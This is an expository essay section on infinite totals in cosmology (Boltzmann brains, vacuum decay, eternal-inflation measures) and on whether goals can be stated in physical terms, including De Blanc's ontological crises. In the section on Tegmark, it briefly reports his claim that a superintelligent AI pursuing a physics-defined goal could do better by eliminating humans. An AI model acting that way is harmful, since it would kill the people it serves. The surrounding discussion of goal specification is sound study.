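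If this is correct, every good life and every bad life in the region will occur again infinitely many times, so the total number of good life-years is infinite whatever anyone does. Dyson, Kleban and Susskind argued that recurrence would also make our own past an extraordinary coincidence. Among all the times when a universe like ours appeared, very few would have begun with an orderly Big Bang, because observers could also arise from disorderly beginnings, which are far more numerous. They therefore suggested that there may be no true cosmological constant.

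### Boltzmann brains

Small fluctuations are much more common than large ones, so an empty universe would produce Boltzmann brains far more often than whole worlds. These brains might have false memories of long lives. The chance that a fluctuation produces a mass m at temperature T is roughly e^(−mc²/kT). For a one-kilogram brain at the temperature of the horizon, this is e^(−3 × 10^69). Even at that probability, infinitely many such brains would form over endless time.

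Boddy and Carroll argue that a cosmological theory has a serious defect if it implies that almost all observers with your exact memories are Boltzmann brains. If the theory is true, you are probably one too. In that case your memories of telescopes and physics lectures are false, and you have no evidence for the theory. Such a theory cannot be both true and supported by evidence. This gives us a reason to look for a mistake in the theory, but it does not show that we are Boltzmann brains.

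Vacuum decay could prevent the problem if it happens before a brain forms by random fluctuation. At any one place, the average wait for decay is 10^615 years, or perhaps 10^5500 at the slow end of the calculated range, far shorter than the wait of about 10^(10^69) years for a brain. But the cosmologist Don Page pointed out that this is not enough if we count observers throughout space. When decay is slower than expansion, the volume of undecayed space keeps growing and eventually contains any number of brains. In Boddy and Carroll's version of the argument, the surviving volume is proportional to e^((3−κ)Ht), where κ is the decay rate h divided by the expansion rate H, so it shrinks only if κ is more than 3.

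Page concluded that our universe is more likely than not to decay within about 20 billion years. The Standard Model gives a value of κ near 10^-605 instead of 3. For decay to be fast enough without new particles, Boddy and Carroll needed a top-quark mass of about 178 GeV, which was 5.6 standard deviations too high in 2013. That mass is now more than 5 GeV above every value in the table of measurements.

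The mismatch suggests that some other assumption is wrong. Page's argument requires us to reason as if we were picked at random from all observers. The physicists James Hartle and Mark Srednicki have objected that we have no evidence of any such selection. Page's argument also requires a particular way of counting in an infinite space. Boddy and Carroll found that if we count only what one observer could ever see, and the bubble's interior collapses, decay only has to happen faster than brains form, which it does if the vacuum is metastable at all. Fading dark energy would remove the problem too. If w is constant and slightly above −1, the horizon's temperature falls as 1/t, and brains become rare so quickly that the expected number at one place is finite and close to zero.

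In 2014 Boddy and Carroll, with Jason Pollack, proposed more radically that the fluctuations never happen. An electron in the lowest energy state of a hydrogen atom does not move around. Repeated measurements would find it in different places, but its quantum state stays the same until something interacts with it. They argued that empty de Sitter space settles into a similar unchanging state. A thermometer placed there would register a temperature, because a thermometer can change and keep a record. Without a thermometer or anything else present, the state does not change, so no brain forms.

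The argument depends on two assumptions. The first is that the full theory allows infinitely many states, so that disturbances can leave through the horizon and never return. If the region is instead a closed system with finitely many states, it does not settle down completely, and recurrences still occur. The second is that quantum states always evolve smoothly. In rival theories where states collapse at random, fluctuations could be real events even in empty space.

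### What early actions are worth if everything recurs

If recurrences occur, the running example has an infinite total under every policy. We can still use a simple two-state model to determine whether saving a civilisation now makes a difference.

Suppose that in each century a region is either alive, producing a trillion good life-years, or empty, producing none. A living region dies out with probability q = 1% per century. An empty one comes alive by chance with probability p = 0.01%, which is unrealistically high but keeps the arithmetic readable. This is a Markov chain, because the chances for the next century depend only on the present state. Policy A saves the region, so it starts alive, while policy B lets it die, so it starts empty.

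Let d be the difference between the two policies in the probability that the region is alive. At the start d is 1. Each century it is multiplied by 1 − p − q, or 0.9899, because living regions die and empty ones revive. The differences over all time add up to

1 + 0.9899 + 0.9899² + … = 1/(p + q) = 99

| Centuries counted | Expected trillions under A | Under B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.5 | 0.4 | 63.1 |
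| 10,000 | 197.0 | 98.0 | 99.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 9,999.0 | 9,900.0 | 99.0 |

Both totals grow without limit, and both averages approach p/(p + q), or 0.99% of a trillion per century. The long-run average does not depend on what anyone did at the start, so an agent told to maximise it would not care whether the region lived or died. The totals still differ, with Policy A better by 99 trillion good life-years, however long we count. With a realistic value of p, the difference would be almost exactly 1/q centuries of life, which is how long the region would be expected to last if it never revived.

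Comparing policies by their difference also removes much of the sensitivity to the decay rate. If the vacuum has a chance h of decaying each century, the difference becomes about 1/(p + q + h). Changing h from 10^-600 to 10^-5000 changes the expected totals by thousands of powers of ten, but the difference is still 99 and the ranking is the same. This is because the effect of the initial choice fades long before the vacuum is likely to decay. If policy A instead created a civilisation that would last until the vacuum decayed, its advantage would be proportional to 1/h, and uncertainty about h would matter again.

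The model also assumes that chance gradually erases the past. This would not happen in a sealed quantum box, whose laws preserve every detail, and Poincaré's theorem depends on that preservation. Suppose that one policy makes a region alternate forever between alive and empty centuries, starting with alive, while another starts with empty. The difference between their running totals goes 1, 0, 1, 0 and never settles. A small chance of decay, h, also solves this problem. If the first century is certain and the region may decay with probability h before each later one, the expected difference is 1/(2 − h), which approaches one half as h approaches zero. The physical risk thus has the same effect as mathematical discounting, and the answer barely depends on the size of the risk as long as it is small.

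Policies that change the vacuum itself are harder to compare. If space is stable and fluctuations are real, a civilisation that triggered decay would prevent infinitely many future lives, good and bad. If space will decay anyway after about 10^615 years, the expected number of lives that fluctuations would produce at one place before then is negligible. Almost no intermediate cases exist, because for decay to be possible but slower than the formation of Boltzmann brains, the lowest value of λ would have to be negative and within about 10^-68 of zero. Under the Standard Model, the value of preserving empty space therefore depends on whether λ ever becomes negative. A top quark about 0.6 GeV lighter than the Particle Data Group's average could change the number of lives at stake from practically none to infinitely many.

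## Eternal inflation and the measure problem

Vacuum decay limits the future of any one place, but may not limit that of space as a whole. If our vacuum decays as slowly as the Standard Model predicts and dark energy is constant, expansion creates undecayed space far faster than bubbles destroy it. Cosmologists call this eternal inflation. Many think it also happened before the Big Bang, at a far higher rate of expansion, and that the observable universe lies in one of infinitely many regions, which together they call the multiverse. If they are right, the number of good life-years ever lived is infinite whatever anyone does.

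### Why inflation continues somewhere

If space expands at a rate H, expansion adds volume at the rate 3H, so the inflating volume grows forever unless it decays at a rate of 3H or more. Linde and Noorbala (2010), in *Measure Problem for Eternal and Non-Eternal Inflation*, note that decay is slower than this in most realistic cases. In a time 1/H, expansion multiplies the volume by e³, or about 20. Even if bubbles destroyed 90% of the inflating space in that time, about twice the original volume would remain.

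Inflation can also be eternal without a barrier for the field to tunnel through. As the field slides slowly down a slope, quantum fluctuations shift it up or down by about H/2π in each time interval 1/H. Where the slope is very gentle, these shifts are larger than the slide, and the field climbs in some places. Inflation lasts longer there, and the extra expansion makes up for the rarity of such places. *Eternal inflation near inflection points* (2025) points out that even extremely rare inflating regions eventually make up most of the volume.

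*Eternal Inflation, Global Time Cutoff Measures, and a Probability Paradox* (Guth and Vanchurin, 2011) gives two reasons to take eternal inflation seriously. Almost all models of inflation seem to lead to it, and the exceptions look contrived. It could also explain why the cosmological constant is more than 120 orders of magnitude smaller than the natural scale of quantum gravity. String theory may allow something like 10^1000 kinds of vacuum, and eternal inflation would produce regions with many of these vacua. Galaxies form only where the constant is tiny, so almost all observers would measure a tiny one.

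If inflation is eternal, every possible event happens infinitely often. Infinitely many people win the lottery and infinitely many lose, so the ratio of winners to losers is undefined. To say that winning is unlikely, cosmologists need a rule, called a measure, for comparing the two groups. *A gentle introduction to the cosmological multiverse* (Janssen, 2026) still describes the choice of a measure as an unsolved problem.

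### A toy multiverse

A toy case illustrates the problem with the obvious rule, which is to count everything that happens before a time T and then let T grow without limit.

Suppose that inflating volume grows as e^(3Ht) and that new regions form in it at a constant rate per unit volume. Half of the regions are gentle, and each contains one good life-year. The other half are harsh, and each contains one bad life-year. Life appears after a delay of 2/H in gentle regions and 1/H in harsh ones.

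The number of regions that form before time t is proportional to e^(3Ht). A gentle region contributes to the count only if it formed before T − 2/H, and a harsh one only if it formed before T − 1/H. The ratio of bad life-years to good ones is therefore

e^(3H(T − 1/H)) / e^(3H(T − 2/H)) = e³ ≈ 20

T cancels, so moving the cutoff later makes no difference. The two kinds of region are equally common, and every region eventually has its life-year. But at any moment, most regions are so young that only the harsh ones have had theirs. *Holographic multiverse and the measure problem* (Vilenkin, 2011) explains that most events lie close to the cutoff wherever we put it, so its shape always matters.

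Now suppose we measure time by the logarithm of the scale factor, which tracks how much space has stretched. The inflating volume still grows exponentially, but the delays before life appears are different. If distances grow by a factor of e^0.5 during that delay in a gentle region and by e^0.8 in a harsh one, there are e^(3 × 0.3), or about 2.5, good life-years for each bad one.

| What we count | Good life-years for each bad one | Share that are good |
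|---|---|---|
| Everything before the same clock time | 0.05 | 5% |
| Everything before space has stretched by the same factor | 2.5 | 71% |
| The whole history of every region that formed before the cutoff | 1 | 50% |

Each row is a valid limit. Relativity does not determine which is correct, because it gives no unique meaning to "the same time" for places beyond each other's horizons. *Quantum Mechanics, Gravity, and the Multiverse* (Nomura 2012) makes the more general point that a carefully chosen cutoff surface can produce any ratio.

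### The main measures

Cosmologists have proposed dozens of measures and tested them against what we observe.

| Measure | What it counts | Main problems |
|---|---|---|
| Proper time | Events before a given time on clocks carried along from a starting surface | Almost all observers should see a much younger universe |
| Scale factor | Events before space has stretched by a given factor | Unclear where space contracts or has stopped expanding |
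| Four-volume | Events before each small patch of space has swept out a given volume of space-time | Can include an event but leave out its cause |
| Causal patch | Events that could send a signal to the end of one worldline | Depends on where the worldline starts; favours a negative cosmological constant |
| Watcher's worldline | Events that one endless worldline passes through | Assumes that collapsing regions bounce |

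The proper-time measure fails because of the youngness paradox. Guth and Vanchurin suggest that the counted volume could grow by a factor of e every 10^-38 seconds. Regions that formed one second later would then outnumber those that formed a second earlier by a factor of e^(10^38). The microwave background cools as a universe ages, so under this measure almost all observers should see a hotter background than we do. Nomura calculates that observers who measure 3 kelvin should outnumber those who measure our 2.725 kelvin by 10^(10^59) to one.

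The scale-factor measure avoids the youngness paradox because it gives no extra weight to regions that form where space expands faster. But Linde and Noorbala show that even a slight change to the clock causes problems. They consider a family of clocks labelled by a number β, where β = 0 is the scale-factor clock. Any positive β brings back the youngness paradox, and any negative β makes Boltzmann brains in cold, empty space the typical observers. This could be evidence that β = 0 is special, or a sign that the whole method is unstable.

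A region with a negative cosmological constant eventually contracts, and a scale-factor clock there runs backwards. The usual remedy is to count the whole contracting phase, which gives such regions extra weight. Vilenkin and Yamada (2019), in *4-volume cutoff measure of the multiverse*, designed a clock that never runs backwards. They divide the starting surface into small patches and add up the volume of each patch over time:

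Ω = ∫ a³ dτ

where τ is the time on a clock carried with the patch. This sum can only increase. In their calculation, the probability of a positive cosmological constant is 8%, compared with 3% for the scale-factor measure. Both figures should rise once the calculation includes the dangers to life in a collapsing region. The new clock still behaves awkwardly around galaxies, where space has stopped expanding. To avoid counting effects without their causes, Vilenkin and Yamada suggest excluding everything that lies in the future of the cutoff surface.

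The causal patch measure counts only the finite region from which one worldline could ever receive signals, rather than the whole multiverse. Bousso, Freivogel and Yang justify this restriction in *Eternal inflation* by arguing that an observer cannot assign a definite geometry to anything beyond the horizon. One notable success of the measure is its prediction that most observers should live at about the time when dark energy starts to dominate, as we do, because a large cosmological constant would quickly empty the patch of galaxies.

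In *Watchers of the multiverse*, Garriga and Vilenkin (2012) object that a typical worldline passes through finitely many regions before it ends, so the result depends on where it began. They also note that the causal patch strongly favours a very small negative cosmological constant. Their own measure follows a single worldline that never ends, because each collapse turns into a new expansion. It counts the events the worldline passes through, corrected so that a bulky experiment counts no more than a compact one. The result then no longer depends on the starting point, but nobody knows whether collapsing regions really re-expand.

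A measure can also be unstable under small changes in physics. Linde and Noorbala compared two models whose only important difference was whether inflation was eternal. Without eternal inflation, the universe can be finite and we can count everything in it. A part of the universe where distances grow by an extra factor of e^10 during inflation then ends up with e^30, or about 10^13, times as much volume. Under the scale-factor measure, this advantage vanishes as soon as inflation becomes eternal, so a slight change in physics could change this ratio by 13 powers of ten. Of the four measures they tested, only the "stationary" measure always avoided such jumps. It starts timing each process when that process begins to grow steadily.

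Observations can eliminate some measures. Guth and Nomura (2012) argue in *What can the observation of nonzero curvature tell us?* that finding positive spatial curvature of about 10^-4 would exclude the whole framework of eternal inflation as currently understood. Negative curvature at that level would exclude every measure that gives more weight to regions that inflate longer. But tests like these are unlikely to leave only one measure.

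### The sleeper and the end of time

Suppose someone flips a fair coin and puts you to sleep for a minute if it lands heads or an hour if it lands tails. You wake up with no idea how long you slept. The obvious probability of heads is 50%.

Under a measure with a time cutoff, the probability of heads is higher than one half. The measure counts awakenings from short sleeps (heads) in experiments that began at least a minute before the cutoff, but awakenings from long sleeps (tails) only in experiments that began at least an hour before it. If the number of experiments in the multiverse grows by a factor Z in 59 minutes, the odds of heads when you wake are Z to 1. If you then go back to sleep until just over an hour after the coin flip, the odds return to even. With a scale-factor cutoff, Z exceeds 1 by only about 2 × 10^-14, so nobody would notice the change, but it is hard to see why the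 odds should change at all.

Bousso, Freivogel and colleagues (2010), in *Eternal inflation predicts that time will end*, explain this by proposing that some sleepers never wake up because time ends first. This is more likely to happen to long sleepers, so waking up is evidence that you slept for only a minute.

Their argument also works without sleep. Suppose everyone is born with a watch that shows one o'clock and lives just long enough to see two o'clock. However late the cutoff is, the same share of the people who have seen one o'clock have not yet seen two. This share is 1 − e^(−γΔt), where γ is the growth rate and Δt is an hour.

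Bousso and colleagues use two imaginary civilisations, both growing exponentially, to answer the objection that these people have not finished their lives. In one, births eventually stop and everyone lives out the full hour. In the other, a comet kills everyone at once. A survey taken before the end would give the same results in both, so only the complete history shows whether some people die early. An eternally inflating universe has no complete history to check, because its relative frequencies are undefined until someone imposes a cutoff. Bousso told National Geographic (2010) that cutoffs cannot be "mere mathematical tools that leave no imprint".

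The argument also implies how soon time is likely to end. Under the scale-factor measure, the chance that time lasts until distances have grown by a factor a is 1/a³. This chance falls to 50% when volumes have doubled, 3.3 billion years from now. Under the causal patch, time ends for a galaxy when it crosses the event horizon, so time ends each year for the galaxies that pass out of reach. This measure gives a 50% chance that time ends within 3.7 billion years and an average of 5.3 billion years left. Nobody could see time end for someone else, because anyone placed to see it would reach the end first.

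Bousso and colleagues say that anyone who rejects the conclusion that time will end must reject one of three assumptions: that inflation is eternal, that a geometric cutoff defines probabilities, or that probabilities are relative frequencies within that cutoff. They do not insist on the conclusion themselves.

Guth and Vanchurin think that time can go on forever even with a cutoff. Mathematicians define the whole numbers by a rule that produces each number from the one before, with no largest number. The laws of physics could similarly define an infinite multiverse step by step, without a measure. The cutoff is then only a device for calculating limits. For example, half the whole numbers up to N are too large to double without exceeding N, however large N is, even though every whole number can be doubled.

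Guth and Vanchurin explain the sleeper's odds in the same way. If the experiments are listed in the order of their coin flips, half are heads, but if they are listed in the order in which the sleepers wake, more than half of any long initial stretch are heads. Both lists contain the same experiments, as with the numbered planets that gave different totals when counted in different orders. They call this effect time-delay bias.

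Their reply shows that a cutoff does not require time to end. But the probabilities still change even though the sleeper learns nothing new, and anyone who acts on such probabilities can end up worse off.

### Two axioms that no measure satisfies

*Is there any coherent measure for eternal inflation?* (Olum, 2012) proposes two axioms. The first is that your probabilities should not change if you learn nothing new and nobody is created or destroyed. The second is that indistinguishable people who meet should agree about anything they can all observe.

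Suppose a machine creates three people every hour, forever. In each group, one person has a blue card in a pocket, the other two have red cards, and nobody has looked. The three can talk to each other, and they know that exactly one of them has the blue card. By the second axiom, each must put the chance of having the blue card at 1/3.

The machine then separates them and rearranges everyone into pairs, each with one blue card and one red, which is possible because there are infinitely many cards of each colour. It matches the two red-card holders from step N with the blue-card holders from steps 2N − 1 and 2N. Everyone knew that this would happen, so nobody has learned anything, and by the first axiom the chance of having a blue card must still be 1/3. But each pair knows that exactly one of its members has a blue card, so by the second axiom the chance must be 1/2. No measure can satisfy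 both axioms here.

Guth and Vanchurin would give up the first axiom. Olum replies that a measure is useless for making decisions if it leads to the following situation. A tiger appears when you are ten seconds' run from two doors, exactly one of which is unlocked. You are 99% sure that it is the front door, but you know that in nine seconds, without learning anything, you will be 99% sure that it is the back door. If you run to the front door, you will expect to die when you get there, but if you run to the back door, you will be running towards a door that you now believe is locked.

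Ending time would satisfy both axioms because it makes the universe finite, and in a finite universe we can just count. Olum sees no reason why a boundary that physicists introduced to control infinities should be real. Some measures satisfy the axioms in certain models by counting whole regions without cutting through anyone's life. But they have other problems, such as predicting that most observers are Boltzmann brains, and they fail once regions collide.

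The argument is persuasive because it requires only an infinite population that the machine can pair off in different proportions, and doesn't depend on the details of inflation. A solution would probably have to deny that the infinite population exists in the ordinary sense, or find a physical reason to prefer one order of counting.

### Probabilities from quantum gravity

Some physicists hope that quantum gravity will provide such a reason. Nomura's 2012 proposal treats the multiverse as a single quantum state, described from one reference frame and only out to a horizon. The ordinary rules of quantum mechanics then give the probabilities, and different universes are possible outcomes rather than distant places that all exist together.

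Nomura and Ugajin (2026) develop a similar idea in *Physical Predictions in Closed Quantum Gravity*. Recent calculations suggest that a closed universe has only one possible physical state, which seems to leave no room for alternative outcomes. They recover alternatives by asking how likely each result is given what observers have already recorded. These probabilities are stable because observers have access to only a small part of the universe. The method gives relative probabilities, and converting them to ordinary ones requires a complete list of alternatives. Nomura and Ugajin also list assumptions that quantum gravity would have to satisfy before the method could describe a realistic universe.

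Other physicists work with Jackiw–Teitelboim (JT) gravity, a simplified theory with one dimension of space. *Density matrix of de Sitter JT gravity* (2026) gets finite probabilities only by imposing a maximum size on the universe. *Probability measures for de Sitter JT gravity* (October 2026) compares several candidate formulas. Only one both gives each classical history a consistent probability and agrees with inflation, but its probabilities add up to infinity. Physicists can therefore use it to calculate how much more likely one history is than another, but not how likely either is.

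*An Observer in de Sitter Space, and Rereading Everett* (2026) focuses on a single observer who carries a clock. Including the clock makes it possible to define entropy for what the observer can measure. This may help with predictions for one observer, but it gives no way to count good life-years across infinitely many regions.

### Doubts about eternal inflation

The measure problem would be much less serious if eternal inflation never happened. Hawking and Hertog (2017), in *A Smooth Exit from Eternal Inflation?*, argue that the usual picture wrongly treats fluctuations as small disturbances of a smooth background, when in eternal inflation they overwhelm the background. They instead describe the surface where eternal inflation ends using a theory without gravity defined on that surface, and find that very irregular surfaces are extremely unlikely. They conjecture that eternal inflation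 produces a finite and fairly smooth universe instead of an infinite patchwork.

The calculation uses a toy theory whose gravitational counterpart is very different from Einstein's theory, so the conjecture needs more support. The conjecture would also solve only part of the problem. In the model, a cosmological constant dominates after the surface and space then expands without end, so the future could still contain infinitely many events even if the number at any one time were finite.

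*Breaking Eternal Inflation* (2025) raises a different objection, arguing that the standard account confuses quantum uncertainty with real fluctuations. A field with an uncertain value does not jump up in some places and down in others unless something makes the value definite. *Addressing the so called quantum/classical "divide" in gravitational contexts* (2025) concludes that there currently seems to be no solid argument for eternal inflation. The objection resembles the claim that Boltzmann brains never form in undisturbed empty space. But most cosmologists think that galaxies grew from fluctuations during inflation, so something must have made those fluctuations definite. Both papers consider theories in which quantum states collapse at random, which can bring eternal inflation back, depending on the details of the collapse.

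*The End of Eternal Inflation* (2012) argues that inflating space becomes too uneven to start new inflating regions after a finite time. *Hitchhiker's Guide to the Swampland* (2025) reviews arguments against eternal inflation from quantum gravity. The physicist Tom Banks has argued that eternal inflation would need infinitely many quantum states, while the entropy of the universe appears to be finite. The review also describes a model in which inflation stretches distances by more than e^400 and then stops. This would look eternal to anyone inside, but the total volume would be finite.

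A law of nature might also prevent any vacuum from lasting long enough to inflate forever. *(No) Eternal Inflation and Precision Higgs Physics* (2008) considers such a law less plausible than eternal inflation but finds that no data contradict the law. The Standard Model predicts that our own vacuum decays far too slowly to obey such a law, so the law would require new particles or dark energy that fades.

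Fading dark energy is more plausible now than in 2010, when Bousso and colleagues cited a "conspicuous lack of evidence" for any change. If dark energy does fade, our region will not inflate forever. The question of whether eternal inflation happened before the Big Bang would still be open. Even the probability that ordinary inflation started depends on the measure used to weigh initial conditions. *Gauge symmetry and the arrow of time* (2025) describes two rival measures, one that makes inflation almost certain and another that gives it a probability of 1 in 10^85.

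### Totals, fractions and one agent's influence

Good and bad life-years both have infinite totals under every policy, so the net total is infinity minus infinity, which is undefined. A cutoff makes the totals finite, but in the toy multiverse the choice of clock determines whether the net total is positive or negative, and so whether the multiverse is good or bad overall. If we stop counting at the same time on every clock, bad life-years outnumber good ones by 20 to 1, and the net total falls towards minus infinity as the cutoff moves later. If we use the stretching of space as the clock, the net total rises towards plus infinity.

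Suppose an agent instead wants to maximise the share of all life-years that are good. Under the measures with a time cutoff, the agent can't change this share, although each cutoff gives it a definite value, such as 5% or 71%.

The reason is what cosmologists call attractor behaviour. Bousso and colleagues write the number of events of kind i before time t as

N_i(t) = C_i e^(γt) + terms that grow more slowly

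The ratio between the numbers of any two kinds of event therefore approaches the ratio of their constants C_i. These ratios depend on the laws of physics and the choice of clock but not on how the multiverse began. Guth and Vanchurin add that changing anything before any chosen date would not affect the limit. Nothing one agent does would affect it either, because infinitely many more events always follow.

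For example, suppose that 71% of life-years are good and an agent adds 10^40 good ones. When the total number of life-years reaches 10^60, the agent has raised the good share by about 3 × 10^-21. When the total reaches 10^100, the increase is about 3 × 10^-61, and in the limit it is zero. Even an agent that could start new inflating regions would not change the limiting share if every kind of vacuum can eventually lead to every other, since the new regions would settle into the same proportions as the rest. The watcher's measure has the same consequence, because nothing that happens early on an endless worldline affects its long-run averages.

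All policies are therefore equally good, so the goal gives no reason to choose one over another. Once we have chosen a time cutoff, the goal still passes all four tests, but only trivially. Every history in which inflation settles into this pattern has a value, all policies tie whichever clock we use, every policy is best, and small changes in belief do not break the tie.

There are two ways to recover some influence. One is to count only a finite region, such as a causal patch, where a single civilisation can make up a noticeable part of the total. The other is to suppose that all agents in identical situations choose alike and that each should choose for all of them. If such agents produce 1% of good life-years and can double their output, the total rises by 1% at every late cutoff. In the toy multiverse, that increases the good share by about 0.05 percentage points with one clock and 0.2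 with the other. The choice of clock could also change the ranking of two policies that help at different times.

### A measure for predictions and a measure for value

Cosmologists choose measures to predict what observers will see, which does not imply that an agent should use the same measure to decide how much different lives matter. Guth and Vanchurin's discussion of betting illustrates the difference between these two uses.

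In their version of the experiment, a sleeper bets with the experimenter, who stays awake. The sleeper pays $1 after a one-minute sleep and receives $Z after a one-hour sleep. Across the multiverse, both sides break even, because Z times as many $1 payments as $Z payments happen before the cutoff. But the experimenter has a 50% chance of gaining $1 and a 50% chance of losing $Z. To her, the bet is fair only if money in the bank grows by a factor of Z in the 59 minutes between the two payment times.

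If we used the cutoff to weigh good life-years, it would therefore discount later ones, as an interest rate discounts future money. With the scale-factor measure, the discount rate today would be about 2 × 10^-10 per year, and a life-year lived when cosmic distances had doubled would count an eighth as much as one lived now. With the proper-time measure, a good life one second from now would count for almost nothing compared with one now.

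Total utilitarians have no reason to accept either discount. The temperature of the microwave background is evidence about which measure makes correct predictions, but not about whether later lives matter less. The discount also appears only when we add up the results for all agents in the same situation. For one agent acting alone, the cutoff eventually moves past every benefit, early or late, so each counts in full.

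If Bousso and colleagues were right that time can end, the discount would reflect a real risk of losing the future, like the discount from vacuum decay. Ten billion good life-years a year, with 5.3 billion years left on average, would give an expected total of about 5 × 10^19, compared with 10^625 if vacuum decay were the only risk. But an agent that was 99% sure that time would end in this way would still get almost all of its expected total from the 1% chance that it would not.

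## Whether values can be stated in the terms of physics

Weighing good life-years, with or without a measure, assumes that "good life-year" has a clear meaning. People have learned to recognise good life-years on Earth, among creatures much like themselves. Tegmark doubts that such terms keep a definite meaning in a goal that covers the entire cosmic future.

Max Tegmark argues that winning a chess game is a clear goal because the context is known and the game ends. A goal for all future life has no such limits. Quantum effects aside, a well-defined version would specify how every particle should be arranged at the end of time. But there may be no well-defined end of time in physics (the argument that eternal inflation implies one rests on disputed assumptions), and particles that reached the right arrangement early would usually not stay in it. It is also unclear which arrangement to choose.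 There are more than 10^(10^100) of them, and most contain no stars, planets or people, so human experience gives little guidance on how good they are.

Tegmark thinks words such as "good", "happy" and "meaningful" describe preferences that evolution gave us, and that they may have no rigorous definition. Some physical quantities seem to have a rigorous definition, and he lists several that an agent could maximise. Of the objections below, only those to entropy and consciousness are his.

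| Quantity to maximise | What could score well |
|---|---|
| Entropy | A uniform, unchanging universe |
| Share of all matter in the form of one organism | A universe packed with people, or with *E. coli* |
| "Causal entropy", a measure of how many futures remain open | An agent that keeps its options open and never uses them |
| An agent's ability to predict the future | A universe in which very little happens |
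| Computational capacity | Huge computers with nothing worth computing |
| Consciousness, measured as integrated information | Ten billion people in unbearable pain, ahead of nine billion happy ones |

Tegmark concludes that nobody has yet found a goal for the universe that appears both definable and desirable. He adds that humans do not seem to be the best solution to any well-defined physics problem, so a superintelligent AI given such a problem as its goal could probably do better by eliminating us.

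A goal stated in physical terms can still fail the definedness test. In an infinite universe, the share of matter in human form depends on the choice of measure, just as the share of good life-years does, and total entropy may be infinite. Someone also has to decide which arrangements of particles count as human.

### Histories and approximate goals

A goal can be about the universe's history rather than its final arrangement. *A Somewhat Vague Proposal for Grounding Ethics in Physics*, a forum post replying to Tegmark, suggests valuing the universe's entire evolution. A commenter noticed that one of Tegmark's own examples, driving to a destination legally, already depends on history, because a car can end up parked in the same place whether or not it ran red lights. A goal about histories, such as "maximise the total number of good life-years ever lived", requires neither an end of time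 nor an arrangement that lasts.

One reply in the discussion was that the final arrangement records the whole history, for instance in a ticket for the offence or a police officer's memory. This may be right if the laws of physics never take two different states to the same state. But a ranking of final arrangements would then be a ranking of histories in a form nobody could read, and it would still require a final arrangement to exist.

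Nor does a goal have to mention particles. A town council can choose between a clinic and a flood wall without knowing where any particle will end up. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains, the standard theory of Leonard Savage requires descriptions of outcomes to be complete only in the ways that matter to their value. Richard Jeffrey's theory doesn't require ultimate outcomes at all. It assigns values directly to propositions, and the value of a proposition p is the average value of the ways in which it could be true:

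Des(p) = Σ Des(pᵢ) P(pᵢ | p)

Suppose p is "the colony survives". If it survives, there is a 70% chance that it thrives and produces a million good life-years, and a 30% chance that it struggles and produces 400,000, so p is worth 820,000. We could divide "thrives" into more detailed cases, whose values would have to average a million, but we never need a complete description of the world. *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* uses Jeffrey's theory to argue that a rational agent can do without values for whole physical worlds. A reviewer objects below the essay that this only hints at a solution, because someone still has to specify what language the propositions are in and how their values change as the agent learns.

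A goal can also leave some options unranked. Many philosophers think that rationality doesn't require anyone to rank, say, two more people learning to read against two more people reaching the age of sixty. Most decision theorists require only that such gaps could be filled without contradiction. A goal with unranked options therefore need not be irrational, though it leaves some choices undecided, and whether to leave those choices for later revision is a separate question.

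These replies show that a goal doesn't need a particle-level definition, but a weaker version of Tegmark's argument still holds. A goal has to be precise enough to distinguish between the available options. The council's options all involve ordinary human lives. A civilisation choosing between biological people now and software minds in the cold future would have to decide whether software experience counts. The more an agent can change the world, the more its choices depend on cases nobody considered when stating the goal.

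### When a better theory removes what you value

Tegmark worries that any goal based on our present understanding could turn out to be undefined. In his example, someone programs an AI to maximise the number of people whose souls go to heaven. The AI first encourages compassion and churchgoing, but then learns enough about human consciousness to conclude that souls do not exist, which leaves its goal undefined.

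If there are no souls, the goal is arguably still defined, because every history contains zero saved souls. All policies then tie, as they did for an agent trying to raise the share of good life-years in an eternally inflating universe. But if the AI is only 99.9999% sure that there are no souls, the remaining one-in-a-million chance will determine everything it does, because its options differ in value only if souls exist.

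De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, says an agent faces an ontological crisis when it replaces its ontology, or model of what exists, with a better one in which its goal no longer has a clear meaning. His example is an agent that has learned classical physics and wants to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. In a quantum model, atoms are not clearly defined objects, and the model may not include them.

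De Blanc proposes translating each state of the new model into the old one and valuing it accordingly. He tests this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four cells. The agent can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells.

The translation, φ, gives each new cell a probability of corresponding to each old one. A second map translates old cells into new ones. A computer search adjusts both maps until each model predicts the other's movements and sensor readings as accurately as possible. For example, moving right in the new model should have the same result as translating into the old model, moving right there and translating back. The value of a new cell is then the average value of the old cells it corresponds to. The last column applies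 φ to a different goal, in which each cell is worth one more than the cell to its left.

| New cell | Corresponding old cell | Value if only the right end counts | Value if each step right adds 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with about equal probability | 0 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 3 |

The agent should still go to the right end, as intuition suggests. De Blanc says that translating into the old model and back nearly recovers the original information, but this overstates the recovery in the middle of the corridor, where cell 3 translates back to itself only 28% of the time. If the agent moves right from cell 3, it will certainly be in cell 4, but the translated prediction gives cell 4 a probability of only 36% and cell 5 50%.

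De Blanc calls his method ad hoc, and it works only for models with finitely many states and becomes impractical for large ones. The search found several solutions, and he reports the best of ten runs. He also leaves open what to do when two models divide time differently, which matters for a goal that adds up value over time. If the new model has two steps for each old one, adding up the translated values doubles every total. More fundamentally, the method matches how two models behave. In the corridor example, the agent's sensors identify both ends, but if nothing observable depends on whether a soul reaches heaven, the search has no sensor readings to determine which new state should inherit that value.

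*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) shows when a concept in one model is guaranteed to be translatable into another. Suppose two models make the same predictions about two observable things but use different hidden variables to explain the connection between them. A variable in one model is guaranteed to be recoverable from the other if you can work out its value from either observable thing alone and, once you know its value, observing one thing doesn't help you predict the other. The temperature of a gas in equilibrium meets both conditions for two well-separated portions of the gas. Without further assumptions, no other kind of variable has this guarantee, because the second model could use one of the observable things as its hidden variable.

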